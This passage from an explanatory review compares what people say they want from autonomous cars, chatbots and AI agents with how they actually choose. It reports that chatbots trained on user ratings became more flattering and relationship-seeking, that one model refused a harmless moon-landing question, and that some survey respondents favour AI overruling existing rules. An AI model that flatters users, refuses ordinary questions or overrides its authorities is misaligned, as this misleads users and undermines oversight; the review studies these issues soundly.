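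The website presented these dilemmas in sessions of 13 and varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number. Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with conjoint analysis, which the Swiss survey about citizenship applicants also used. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so visitors saved the young in about three out of four dilemmas where they had to choose between the two.

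Awad and colleagues called the three strongest of these preferences "building blocks" for discussion, not rules for cars, and wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion. In 2017 a German ethics commission had proposed that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three, the preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues predicted that any government with such a rule would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children.

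Visitors had never faced such a crash in a driverless car, and their answers had no real consequences. They had also chosen to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of their countries' populations. The public's reaction to a real crash would be a better test of the predicted backlash. Awad and colleagues accepted that preferences might change once driverless cars had killed identifiable people.

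### What happened when people could choose equality

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this restriction affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The others could also choose a car that treats men's and women's lives equally. Of those who had to favor one sex, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

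In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although it could equally have said that the car should kill both groups indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had asked another 843 people the questions with a less flattering version of the third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex.

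Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age. Most of these settings agreed with the visitors' earlier decisions. The clear exception was social status, where people favoured high-status characters in their decisions but equality on the sliders.

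The slider results are less independent of the clicks than they seem, because each slider started at a position estimated from that visitor's decisions. Awad and colleagues found similar results among people who had moved the relevant slider, but the starting point could still have influenced where they left it. The two teams disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

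Both results could be accurate, because a person who would save the child in a particular crash may not want engineers to program every car to favour children. But a manufacturer has to choose one rule. If it had based that rule on visitors' clicks, its cars would have favoured executives over homeless people, a preference most of the same visitors rejected when they could say so directly.

### Approving of a car and buying it

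People can also morally approve of how a car behaves without wanting to own it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people in the United States, who were each paid 25 cents. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

In another survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people and 50 for one that would protect them at all costs. When 393 people considered a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, the median likelihood of buying was 21 with the law and 59 without it.

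Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person would rather ride in a car that puts its passengers first. A law could require cars to minimise deaths, but it might also lead to more deaths by discouraging people from using driverless cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a region, while driverless cars would kill 100 if they protected their passengers and 95 if they minimised deaths. If the law delayed the switch to driverless cars by one year, it would cause 900 extra deaths. It would then save five lives a year, so it would take 180 years to make up for the delay.

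That argument depends on what people would actually buy, but the respondents only imagined buying. Surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products, so the medians are a poor guide to actual sales. The gap between the two kinds of car might be more reliable, but the survey may have exaggerated that too, because respondents had just read about a crash in which the car would kill them and a relative, while someone in a showroom may be thinking about the price.

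The obvious check would be to sell two cars that differ only in how they weigh their passengers' safety against other people's. In 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that "Actual consumer choices cannot yet be recorded". Counting trips in today's robotaxis would not show which rule people prefer unless passengers knew how the cars made this trade-off. Shariff gave the news service Inside Science a more realistic example, a car's position on the road. This rarely looks like a moral choice, but over millions of trips it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Researchers could tell passengers about that effect and see whether they still choose the car that gives cyclists more room.

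### From votes to a chatbot's principles

AI companies can put the public's answers into a system much more directly. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A model compares possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices help train Claude.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, went from votes to a trained model in five steps:

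1. They told participants that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how it should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes.
2. They removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275 of the 1,127 that people had submitted.
3. They kept the statements with the broadest agreement until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
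4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

To measure agreement in the third step, the researchers used software that sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups, so the score for each statement was

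score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.723. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, 78.5% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38, so the researchers would leave it out.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring makes that less of a problem than in a simple vote, because no statement could pass unless at least 72% of each group agreed. But the scoring does not protect minorities who don't form a group of their own. If 5% of each group were blind and rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

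About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic did. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked both models whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer.

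The researchers also gave both models questions from opinion polls. The public's model's answers were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. That makes sense if people wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views. A developer who had surveyed the same people's political opinions and trained a model to copy them would have built something they had not asked for.

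Huang and colleagues had paid raters chat with two models at a time and choose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They found no clear difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference on harm, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. But they call the harm score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

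These raters were not the voters. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution or ask the voters whether it behaved as they had intended. The voters may not have used a chatbot before, since people qualified if they had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends. But they had a reason to answer honestly if they believed their votes would shape a real system. Economists would call this a consequential survey. To check the result, the researchers could let the voters use both models for a few weeks without knowing which was which. They could then see which model the voters kept using and ask whether it followed the principles they had supported.

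### From ratings to OpenAI's rules

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses instead of principles. They reviewed material related to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, but did not read the rules themselves. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. One prompt, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asked for a sexually explicit novella about a honeymoon in Santorini.

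OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. When they disagreed, either an AI model or a researcher proposed a change to the rules. OpenAI tested whether the AI's proposals brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. For the researcher's proposals, an AI model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. Staff then decided which changes to adopt.

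The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it seems. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It may therefore have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and other prompts could have produced a different figure.

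According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI did not adopt either change. It said that erotica needed more research, and it worried that campaigns could use tailored content to target individuals on a large scale.

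OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings on political content. Someone who ranks a tailored speech first may only be judging whether it answers the request well, without considering what would happen if a campaign requested a million of them. But the participants should have had a chance to hear that argument and respond. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them, which would have been an easy way to find out whether it had understood their rankings.

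Participants judged actual responses, which is closer to using a chatbot than voting on whether it should be "respectful", but the responses were to other people's requests. After a rule changes, OpenAI could check whether users who ask for political content rephrase or abandon their requests less often. That would show whether the new rule suits those users, but not whether it is acceptable to the people the content is meant to persuade.

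### Learning principles from people's reasons

A choice between two responses does not show why someone made it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase it in English. The other is longer and asks what the two strange words mean. A reviewer preferred the longer one because they thought the shorter one was dismissive and a little "snarky". Without that explanation, the choice could be misread as a sign that chatbots should give more detail.

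The Duke University researchers therefore developed a way to write a constitution from people's reasons. An AI model rewrote each reason as a general principle, software grouped similar principles, and the model summarised each group. The researchers kept the five principles that best predicted which responses people preferred. They added five more from PRISM, a survey in which people described how they thought AI should behave. For comparison, they used an older method to produce ten principles from people's choices alone.

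Then they recruited 101 people to judge the results. Of the 51 who compared the two complete constitutions, 41 personally preferred the new one and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 saw individual principles from both lists and had no clear preference. The largest difference in their ratings was on fairness, where the older method's principles scored higher.

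This may be because most principles from the older method are about style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", and few people would object to any one of them. Only someone who sees the whole list will notice that it contains nothing about bias or harm. In Huang and colleagues' process, people voted on statements one at a time, so their votes could not show whether they would have accepted the finished constitution.

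Bell and colleagues' comparison does not show that the new constitution did better because it used people's reasons. Half of it came from PRISM, which the older method did not use. People who preferred the new constitution often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which were much more common in PRISM than in the reasons people gave for choosing between responses. A comparison without the PRISM principles would show how much the reasons contributed.

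The difference between the two sources also matters to anyone hoping to learn norms from behaviour alone. People rarely mention a problem that the system already avoids. Pedestrians who have only seen carts that stop for children would have little reason to mention children when asked what they liked about the carts, even if they thought stopping for them was the most important rule.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model with the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. They judged the responses themselves to avoid exposing survey participants to toxic material, so the 101 judges never interacted with either model, and their answers did not determine how either would behave. Bell and colleagues say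 that the people affected should discuss and approve such a constitution before a developer uses it. Those people could also try a model trained on it before deciding.

### Asking about AI agents

More recently, companies have consulted the public about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum in November 2025 in which six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, consulted 503 people from the United States and India. Participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

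These participants had learned more about agents than most users will. That makes their opinions more useful for deciding what the rules should be, but less useful for predicting what ordinary users will do. A company could check whether users who have to approve each purchase catch an agent's mistakes or soon start approving everything unread. If users stop reading, the participants may still be right that people should have control over their agents, but the company would need a better way to give them that control.

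It is less clear what the companies did with the answers. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports participants' views but does not name any product that Meta changed because of them. Stanford planned a larger forum for 2026. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes an international survey on trust in agents that the Collective Intelligence Project ran alongside the first forum. *Democracy and AI* reports results from the Project's wider survey programme, in which 28% of participants thought that AI should be able to overrule existing rules or authorities when it expects better results. An agent's developer could not turn that figure into a rule without knowing which rules and results participants had in mind.

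Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way for people to contribute to many more policy discussions by having AI agents deliberate for them. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred having their own agent to giving their views to a single AI model. Satisfaction with the agents was 68% of the way from satisfaction with the single model to satisfaction with taking part directly.

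In separate experiments, agents moved policies towards the views of the people they represented, but agents instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence. If the resulting policy mattered to people, they would have a reason to tell their agents to be stubborn, like the mall residents who exaggerated their safety ratings to slow down the carts. Participants might also be satisfied with an agent that had misrepresented them. Researchers could check for misrepresentation by having people discuss some of the same policies themselves, then comparing what the people and their agents agreed to.

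## What people say they want from AI assistants and what they reward

The companies that consulted the public about chatbots rarely checked whether the same people then preferred chatbots that followed their advice. This can be checked with PRISM, the dataset from which Bell and colleagues took half of their constitution. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered its survey about how AI should behave, and most of them then talked to real chatbots and rated the responses.

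### What participants asked for

In the survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was for an AI model to be, for example, factual, safe or creative. They also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary model how to behave. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then held conversations with models, typically six each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

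*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the written instructions. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value reached 25%. Between 21% and 23% asked for each of friendliness, usefulness, politeness and protection from harm, and 18% objected to AI that was biased or tried to influence people's opinions.

Participants who asked for truth often meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to present all sides, some wanted it to rely on expert sources, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. Participants also disagreed about whether AI should seem human, with 131 in favour and 76 against. Many attached conditions, for example that a model should sound human only if a user asks it to.

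These figures are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Participants also wrote whatever came to mind first, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the response with the most mistakes. These participants may still have cared about truth, since someone who wants a true answer will pick a false one if they can't tell the difference.

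### Three ways to measure a quality

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether participants gave higher ratings to responses with the qualities they had called important. The study used 29,347 responses from 21 models. Each participant rated several responses to the same message, so the comparison was not affected by some people giving higher scores or asking easier questions.

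To find out whether someone who values factual responses rewards them, a researcher needs a measure of how factual each response is. Chen and colleagues measured each of seven qualities in three ways:

- They counted something in the text. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety, phrases such as "be careful".
- They combined 12 features of the text, including length and formatting, and gave more weight to those that best predicted how good other participants thought a response was on that quality.
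- They used the reputation of the model that wrote the response, meaning the average score other participants had given that model for the quality.

They then estimated how much a person's priorities changed the effect of a quality on that person's ratings:

effect on rating = average effect + γ × relative importance

The effect is how many points a response gains when its measure of the quality is one standard deviation higher. Relative importance is how far above their own average a participant rated that quality in the survey, also in standard deviations. If γ is zero, knowing someone's priorities doesn't help predict what they reward.

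| Measure of the quality | Average γ, measure used alone | Average γ, all three used together |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the text | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Model's reputation | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Stated priorities therefore matched ratings when the researchers used models' reputations, but not when they used simple counts. The effect was small even with reputations. Suppose Ana rates safety one standard deviation above her own average and Ben rates it one below his. With a γ of 0.85, a model whose safety reputation is one standard deviation higher gains 1.7 points more from Ana than from Ben. By comparison, the best and worst responses to the same message were typically 52 points apart.

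The counts probably failed because they were poor measures of what participants meant. Counts of cautious phrases were almost unrelated to how safe people thought a response was, and counts of numbers and capitalised words were almost unrelated to how factual it seemed. Someone who wants factual answers may consistently reward responses that seem factual, but a researcher relying on these counts could wrongly conclude that the person's stated priority had no bearing on their choices.

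Reputations also have a statistical advantage, because averaging many people's opinions removes much of the noise. It is unclear how much better they would do than a text measure with equally little noise. Models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others, so the results could have reflected overall quality. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the reputation for a different quality, such as safety with creativity. The average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so participants' priorities were informative about particular qualities.

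### Asking for shorter answers

Length had the strongest relationship with ratings of anything Chen and colleagues measured in the text, though the survey didn't ask about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after accounting for its other features and the model that wrote it. Relevance to the message added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

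The models in PRISM had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, and half of their responses had 57 words or fewer. Participants may have preferred a full paragraph to two sentences, but that wouldn't mean they would prefer three pages to two.

Participants also wrote comments after their conversations. At least 7% asked for shorter answers at some point, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. These requests helped predict ratings. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers after every other conversation would give length 6.2 points less weight than someone who never did. That would cancel the usual preference for longer responses, although few participants asked so consistently. When the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, the difference was 3.5 points.

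Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. Their unadjusted importance ratings did somewhat, mainly because people who thought it important for AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues had not expected this.

A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness. However, participants rated the seven qualities before talking to any of the models and wrote their comments afterwards. The comments may have been more informative because they were specific, or because people had already read some responses and found them too long. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a new group about length before their first conversation.

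The comments are also incomplete. Chen and colleagues found the requests with software that they estimate missed about four in five, mostly indirect ones.

### Predicting the next choice

A company that personalises a chatbot needs to predict which response a particular user will prefer. Chen and colleagues tested such predictions on pairs of responses from conversations they had set aside. A simple model that used no personal information picked the higher-rated response in 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

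The simple model, which used no personal information, was right for about 65.8% of pairs. Adding a participant's stated priorities did not improve its accuracy, and adding demographic information made it slightly worse. The most useful personal information, such as requests about length in other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction per 1,000 pairs. Using a more flexible model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points, or about 11 more per 1,000.

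People varied in how much weight they gave to length, so the small gain doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing. With ratings standardised for each person, the weight averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But six conversations per person are too few to show who cares more about length. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that separate estimates of each participant's preference from two halves of their conversations would have a correlation of only about 0.04. By the formula that gave a reliability of 0.73 for the average of four road crossings, the estimates would need about 65 conversations per participant to reach a reliability of 0.5.

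People's earlier choices can predict their next decision better than their stated preferences do when the decisions are closely similar. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later, the participants chose between 13 similar pairs themselves. An agent given a person's earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, while one given only the instructions matched 71%. An agent given just two earlier choices did as well as the one given the instructions.

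The participants' writing seems to have been the main problem, because instructions written by an AI model did about as well as the choices. Participants also didn't know which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the more accurate one about as often as they would have by guessing.

Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well they copied people's choices, though some people might reconsider those choices. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances of winning by four, so standard economic theory predicts that people who choose the $30 option in the first pair will also choose it in the second. Learning from past choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people who often switched this way. An agent that learns from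 those choices will copy the switch even if its user would call it a mistake.

### PRISM participants two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back in 2025 to try models trained on the ratings they had given in 2023. The 530 who returned compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Meta's Llama model
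- a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version that also adapted to each participant's own ratings
- a version that received a written description of the participant

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above the ordinary one. They rated the version that also adapted to the individual 5.8 points above the ordinary one, so about three-quarters of the improvement came without personalisation. The version with the written description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, partly because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and did not optimise the instructions, so a leading commercial chatbot might make better use of such a description.

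The researchers also had an AI model play each participant, hold its own conversations and rank the four versions. The model produced the same overall order as the humans, but it identified the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants themselves ranked their highest-rated version first only 69% of the time.

Training on ratings also changed how the chatbots behaved. Another AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for flattery and excessive agreement, 0.63 higher for trying to build a personal relationship, and 0.46 higher for giving specific advice. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point on a trait was associated with a higher rating from participants, by 2.2 points for flattery, 1.1 for relationship-seeking, and 4.9 for specific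 advice.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that specific advice accounts for about 2.2 points of the trained versions' advantage, flattery for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are associations, so they don't prove that flattery itself raised the ratings, but they suggest that the training improved the chatbot mostly in ways its users would endorse.

### When people reward what they may regret

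PRISM-X does not show whether participants later regretted rewarding flattery, because Kirk and colleagues did not follow up on the conversations' effects. They cite other research in which flattering AI made people behave less considerately towards others and repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI led some people to become attached to it. Some users may want that kind of relationship. In the written instructions, 43 participants asked for it and 15 rejected it.

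Ratings are a good guide to qualities that a reader can judge immediately. Someone who has just read an answer knows best whether it was too long for them, and a general statement about liking concise writing adds little. Ratings are a much worse guide to qualities that take time or expertise to judge. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to open a café, and one response praises it while another points out that she has underestimated the rent. She may honestly rate the praise higher that evening, but lose her savings a year later if she follows the plan.

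Her general statement that AI should tell the truth would be a better guide in this case, because her rating couldn't reflect a consequence she hadn't yet seen. But such statements are easy to make and leave much undecided, such as how blunt the chatbot should be. A developer could tell raters about the mistake in the rent before they choose, or ask them again months later. Those later judgements can mislead too, because a good plan may fail through bad luck.

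People's general statements have the advantage of being stable. When participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%. But broad statements are easy to agree with, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance.

The participants also found it more acceptable for a chatbot to ask about their preferences than to infer them. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they gave an average of 74 to methods that asked for their preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that inferred preferences from information such as their chat history or demographics. A company might therefore have reason to ask users what they want, even if it could predict their choices more accurately by watching them.

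### How people describe their use of AI

Conversation records let researchers check what people say about their own use of AI. Anthropic (2025) had an AI model interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, and 65% said that AI mainly helped them do tasks, while 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. But in Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, people worked with it on 47% of tasks and handed 49% over to it.

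That difference is weak evidence that the professionals misdescribed their work. The records came from other people, and many of the professionals may have used other companies' chatbots. The interview figure is also a share of people, while the figure from the records is a share of tasks. If everyone collaborated with AI on 55% of their tasks, all of them could truthfully say that they mainly collaborated. Anthropic later reported that collaboration had become more common than delegation again by November 2025, and the trade publication PPC Land gives its share as 52%.

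The interviews with 125 creative professionals are more revealing. All of them said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described, in the same conversation, times when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". The interviewers found this contradiction by asking what had actually happened, without needing usage records.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares participants' descriptions of how they used chatbots with the chat histories they then donated. It distinguishes between asking AI to settle a personal question and asking it for help in thinking the question through. Participants ranked asking AI to settle questions third among their uses, but it was the most common use in their chat histories. They ranked asking for help in thinking questions through second, but it came second to last in the histories.

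When one of a person's three most common uses asked AI to settle a question, the person left it out or put it near the bottom of their list 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Participants may have been embarrassed, or they may have remembered thinking about a decision but forgotten asking the chatbot to make it.

A survey can describe differences between groups fairly well even if the figures themselves are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to samples of their Claude sessions. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher figures, and so did people in occupations where Claude already did more of the work. The figures were higher than the share of tasks Claude did in those occupations according to the records, but respondents were estimating what AI could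 do, which may be more than they had asked it to do.

### Approving every action, or watching for mistakes

Participants in Stanford's forum on AI agents were more open to risky uses if the agent had to ask for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users handle approvals in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve its own actions.

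About 20% of sessions ran entirely without manual approval among people with fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

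The records fit that interpretation but don't establish it. They don't show whether someone who has turned approvals off is watching closely or has stepped away. New users' frequent approvals partly reflect the default setting, so they are poor evidence of how much control new users want. The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the results in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day.

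Users of other agents may supervise them differently. In records of software that other companies built on Claude, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. That seems to be the reverse of what the forum participants wanted, but complex tasks are not necessarily risky. A failed attempt to write a compiler harms nobody, whereas someone can lose money through a step as simple as entering the wrong account number.

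People may supervise an agent that spends their money more closely than one that writes code. If they also stop approving purchases one by one, the developer could require approval only for large or irreversible ones. The developer would have to ask users whether they would accept that, since the records only show which of the available settings they chose.

### How far the comparison with carts goes

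People who say that AI should be factual or that carts should be safe are answering an abstract question, but they later encounter a particular AI response or cart. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that cart designers should ask about details people can notice, such as "Did it come too close?" Researchers should also be careful about how they measure safety. If the walkers who care most about safety don't prefer carts that keep a greater distance, they may be judging safety by whether a cart slows down, in which case distance was the wrong measure.

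PRISM would be much harder to repeat with carts on a pavement. Participants in PRISM could take their time comparing four answers to the same message, and a bad answer couldn't hurt them. A pedestrian meets one cart at a time and never sees how another would have behaved at that moment. The pedestrian may also have to move before forming an opinion, because waiting to see what the cart does could mean being hit.

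Rating a chatbot is also different from using it. Kirk and colleagues recorded which of the four versions people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourite by these measures matched the favourite by people's ratings, rankings and other stated judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. People also write more when they have to keep correcting a chatbot, so writing more isn't always a sign of approval. But ratings in PRISM are more like the safety scores people give after meeting a robot than the steps they take to avoid it.

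## Combining survey answers with observed behaviour

A designer who has some records of real behaviour can use them to correct survey answers. Cheap talk and certainty questions also adjust the answers, but without observations nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. Transport economists estimate it from observations by fitting one statistical model to both kinds of data. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed such joint models around 1990, and in 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a way to test the models' main assumption, that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in real life, even if they misjudge how often they would do something. If this holds, designers can use the survey to estimate the trade-offs and the observations to estimate how often people act.

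### Shared trade-offs on different scales

Suppose a cart is about to overtake a walker, who can carry on or step aside. A joint model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(μ × V_i) / Σ_j exp(μ × V_j)

P(i) is the probability that a person chooses option i, and V_i is that option's score. The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the situation's features, such as the cart's speed. Σ_j adds up the terms for all the options. The scale parameter, μ, shows how closely choices follow the scores. A higher μ means that choices depend less on mood, distraction and anything else the model leaves out.

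Researchers set μ to 1 for real choices and estimate it for survey answers. They use the same weights for both but give each its own constants, because the constants control the overall share of people who choose each option.

We can estimate only μ times each weight from a survey alone, so people may be making the same trade-offs in both settings even if every survey weight is twice the field weight. The invented weights below apply to the score for carrying on, and the score for stepping aside is fixed at zero.

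| Source | Weight per metre of distance | Weight per m/s of speed | Extra distance that offsets 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.67 m |
| Field, same trade-off | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.67 m |
| Field, different trade-off | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1.5 m |

The last column is the speed weight divided by the distance weight, ignoring the minus sign. In the second row, both weights are half the survey's, so μ is 2 and the survey answers were more consistent than the real choices. That could happen if the survey included only distance and speed, while walkers in a corridor also had shopping and children to think about. No single value of μ can turn the survey's weights into those in the third row.

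Suppose a survey correctly measures how much more room people need when a cart goes faster, but greatly overstates how many will carry on. When a cart passes 1.5 metres away at 2 metres a second, 65% of respondents say they would carry on, but only 27% of people in a trial do. With the weights in the second row, a field constant of −1.1 reproduces the 27%, because −1.1 + 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 2 is −1, and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) is 0.27. The model then predicts that 20% will carry on at 3 metres a second, and that passing 0.67 metres further away will bring the figure back to 27%.

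If the third row is correct, 13% of people will carry on beside the faster cart. If the cart passes 0.67 metres further away, that will rise only to 18%. It would have to pass 1.5 metres further away to restore the original 27%.

A joint model is most useful when the trial can't vary everything. If safety rules limit the cart to one speed, the trial can still estimate the weight for distance. The survey's distance weight is twice the trial's, so μ is 2, and halving the survey's speed weight gives an estimate of −0.4 for the trial. But a trial at one speed can't show whether that speed weight is correct. Designers should therefore test at least two safe speeds, even if they plan to rely on the survey for other speeds.

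### Testing the shared trade-offs

To test the assumption, researchers fit one model to the survey, another to the field data and a joint model to both. Each has a log-likelihood, L, which measures how probable the model makes the choices people actually made. Values closer to zero are better. The test statistic is

2 × (L_survey + L_field − L_joint)

Forcing the weights to share one trade-off can't improve the fit, so researchers test whether it worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. The two separate models of the cart have four weights in total, while the joint model has two weights and a scale, so the test has one degree of freedom and the usual 5% threshold is 3.84. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood. If the separate log-likelihoods are −210 and −160 and the joint one is −371, the statistic is 2 and the researchers can keep the shared weights. If the joint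 one is −376, the statistic is 12 and they should reject them. A small trial may pass only because it has too few observations to reveal a difference.

When the test fails, researchers can let one weight at a time differ between the sources and see which change repairs the fit. If it is the speed weight, they should take that weight from the field and share only the others. They should not average the two speed weights, because the average would not describe people's answers in the survey or their behaviour in the corridor. They should also look for a cause of the difference, such as a sketch that conveys speed poorly.

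The test can also fail because the scale differs between options. Hensher and Louviere (1998), in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, combined survey answers and real trips by Australian commuters. With the scale for real trips set to 1, the survey scales ranged from 0.40 for sharing a car to 0.56 for taking a train. When they also let the scale for real trips differ between options, commuters generally seemed less sensitive to fares and travel times.

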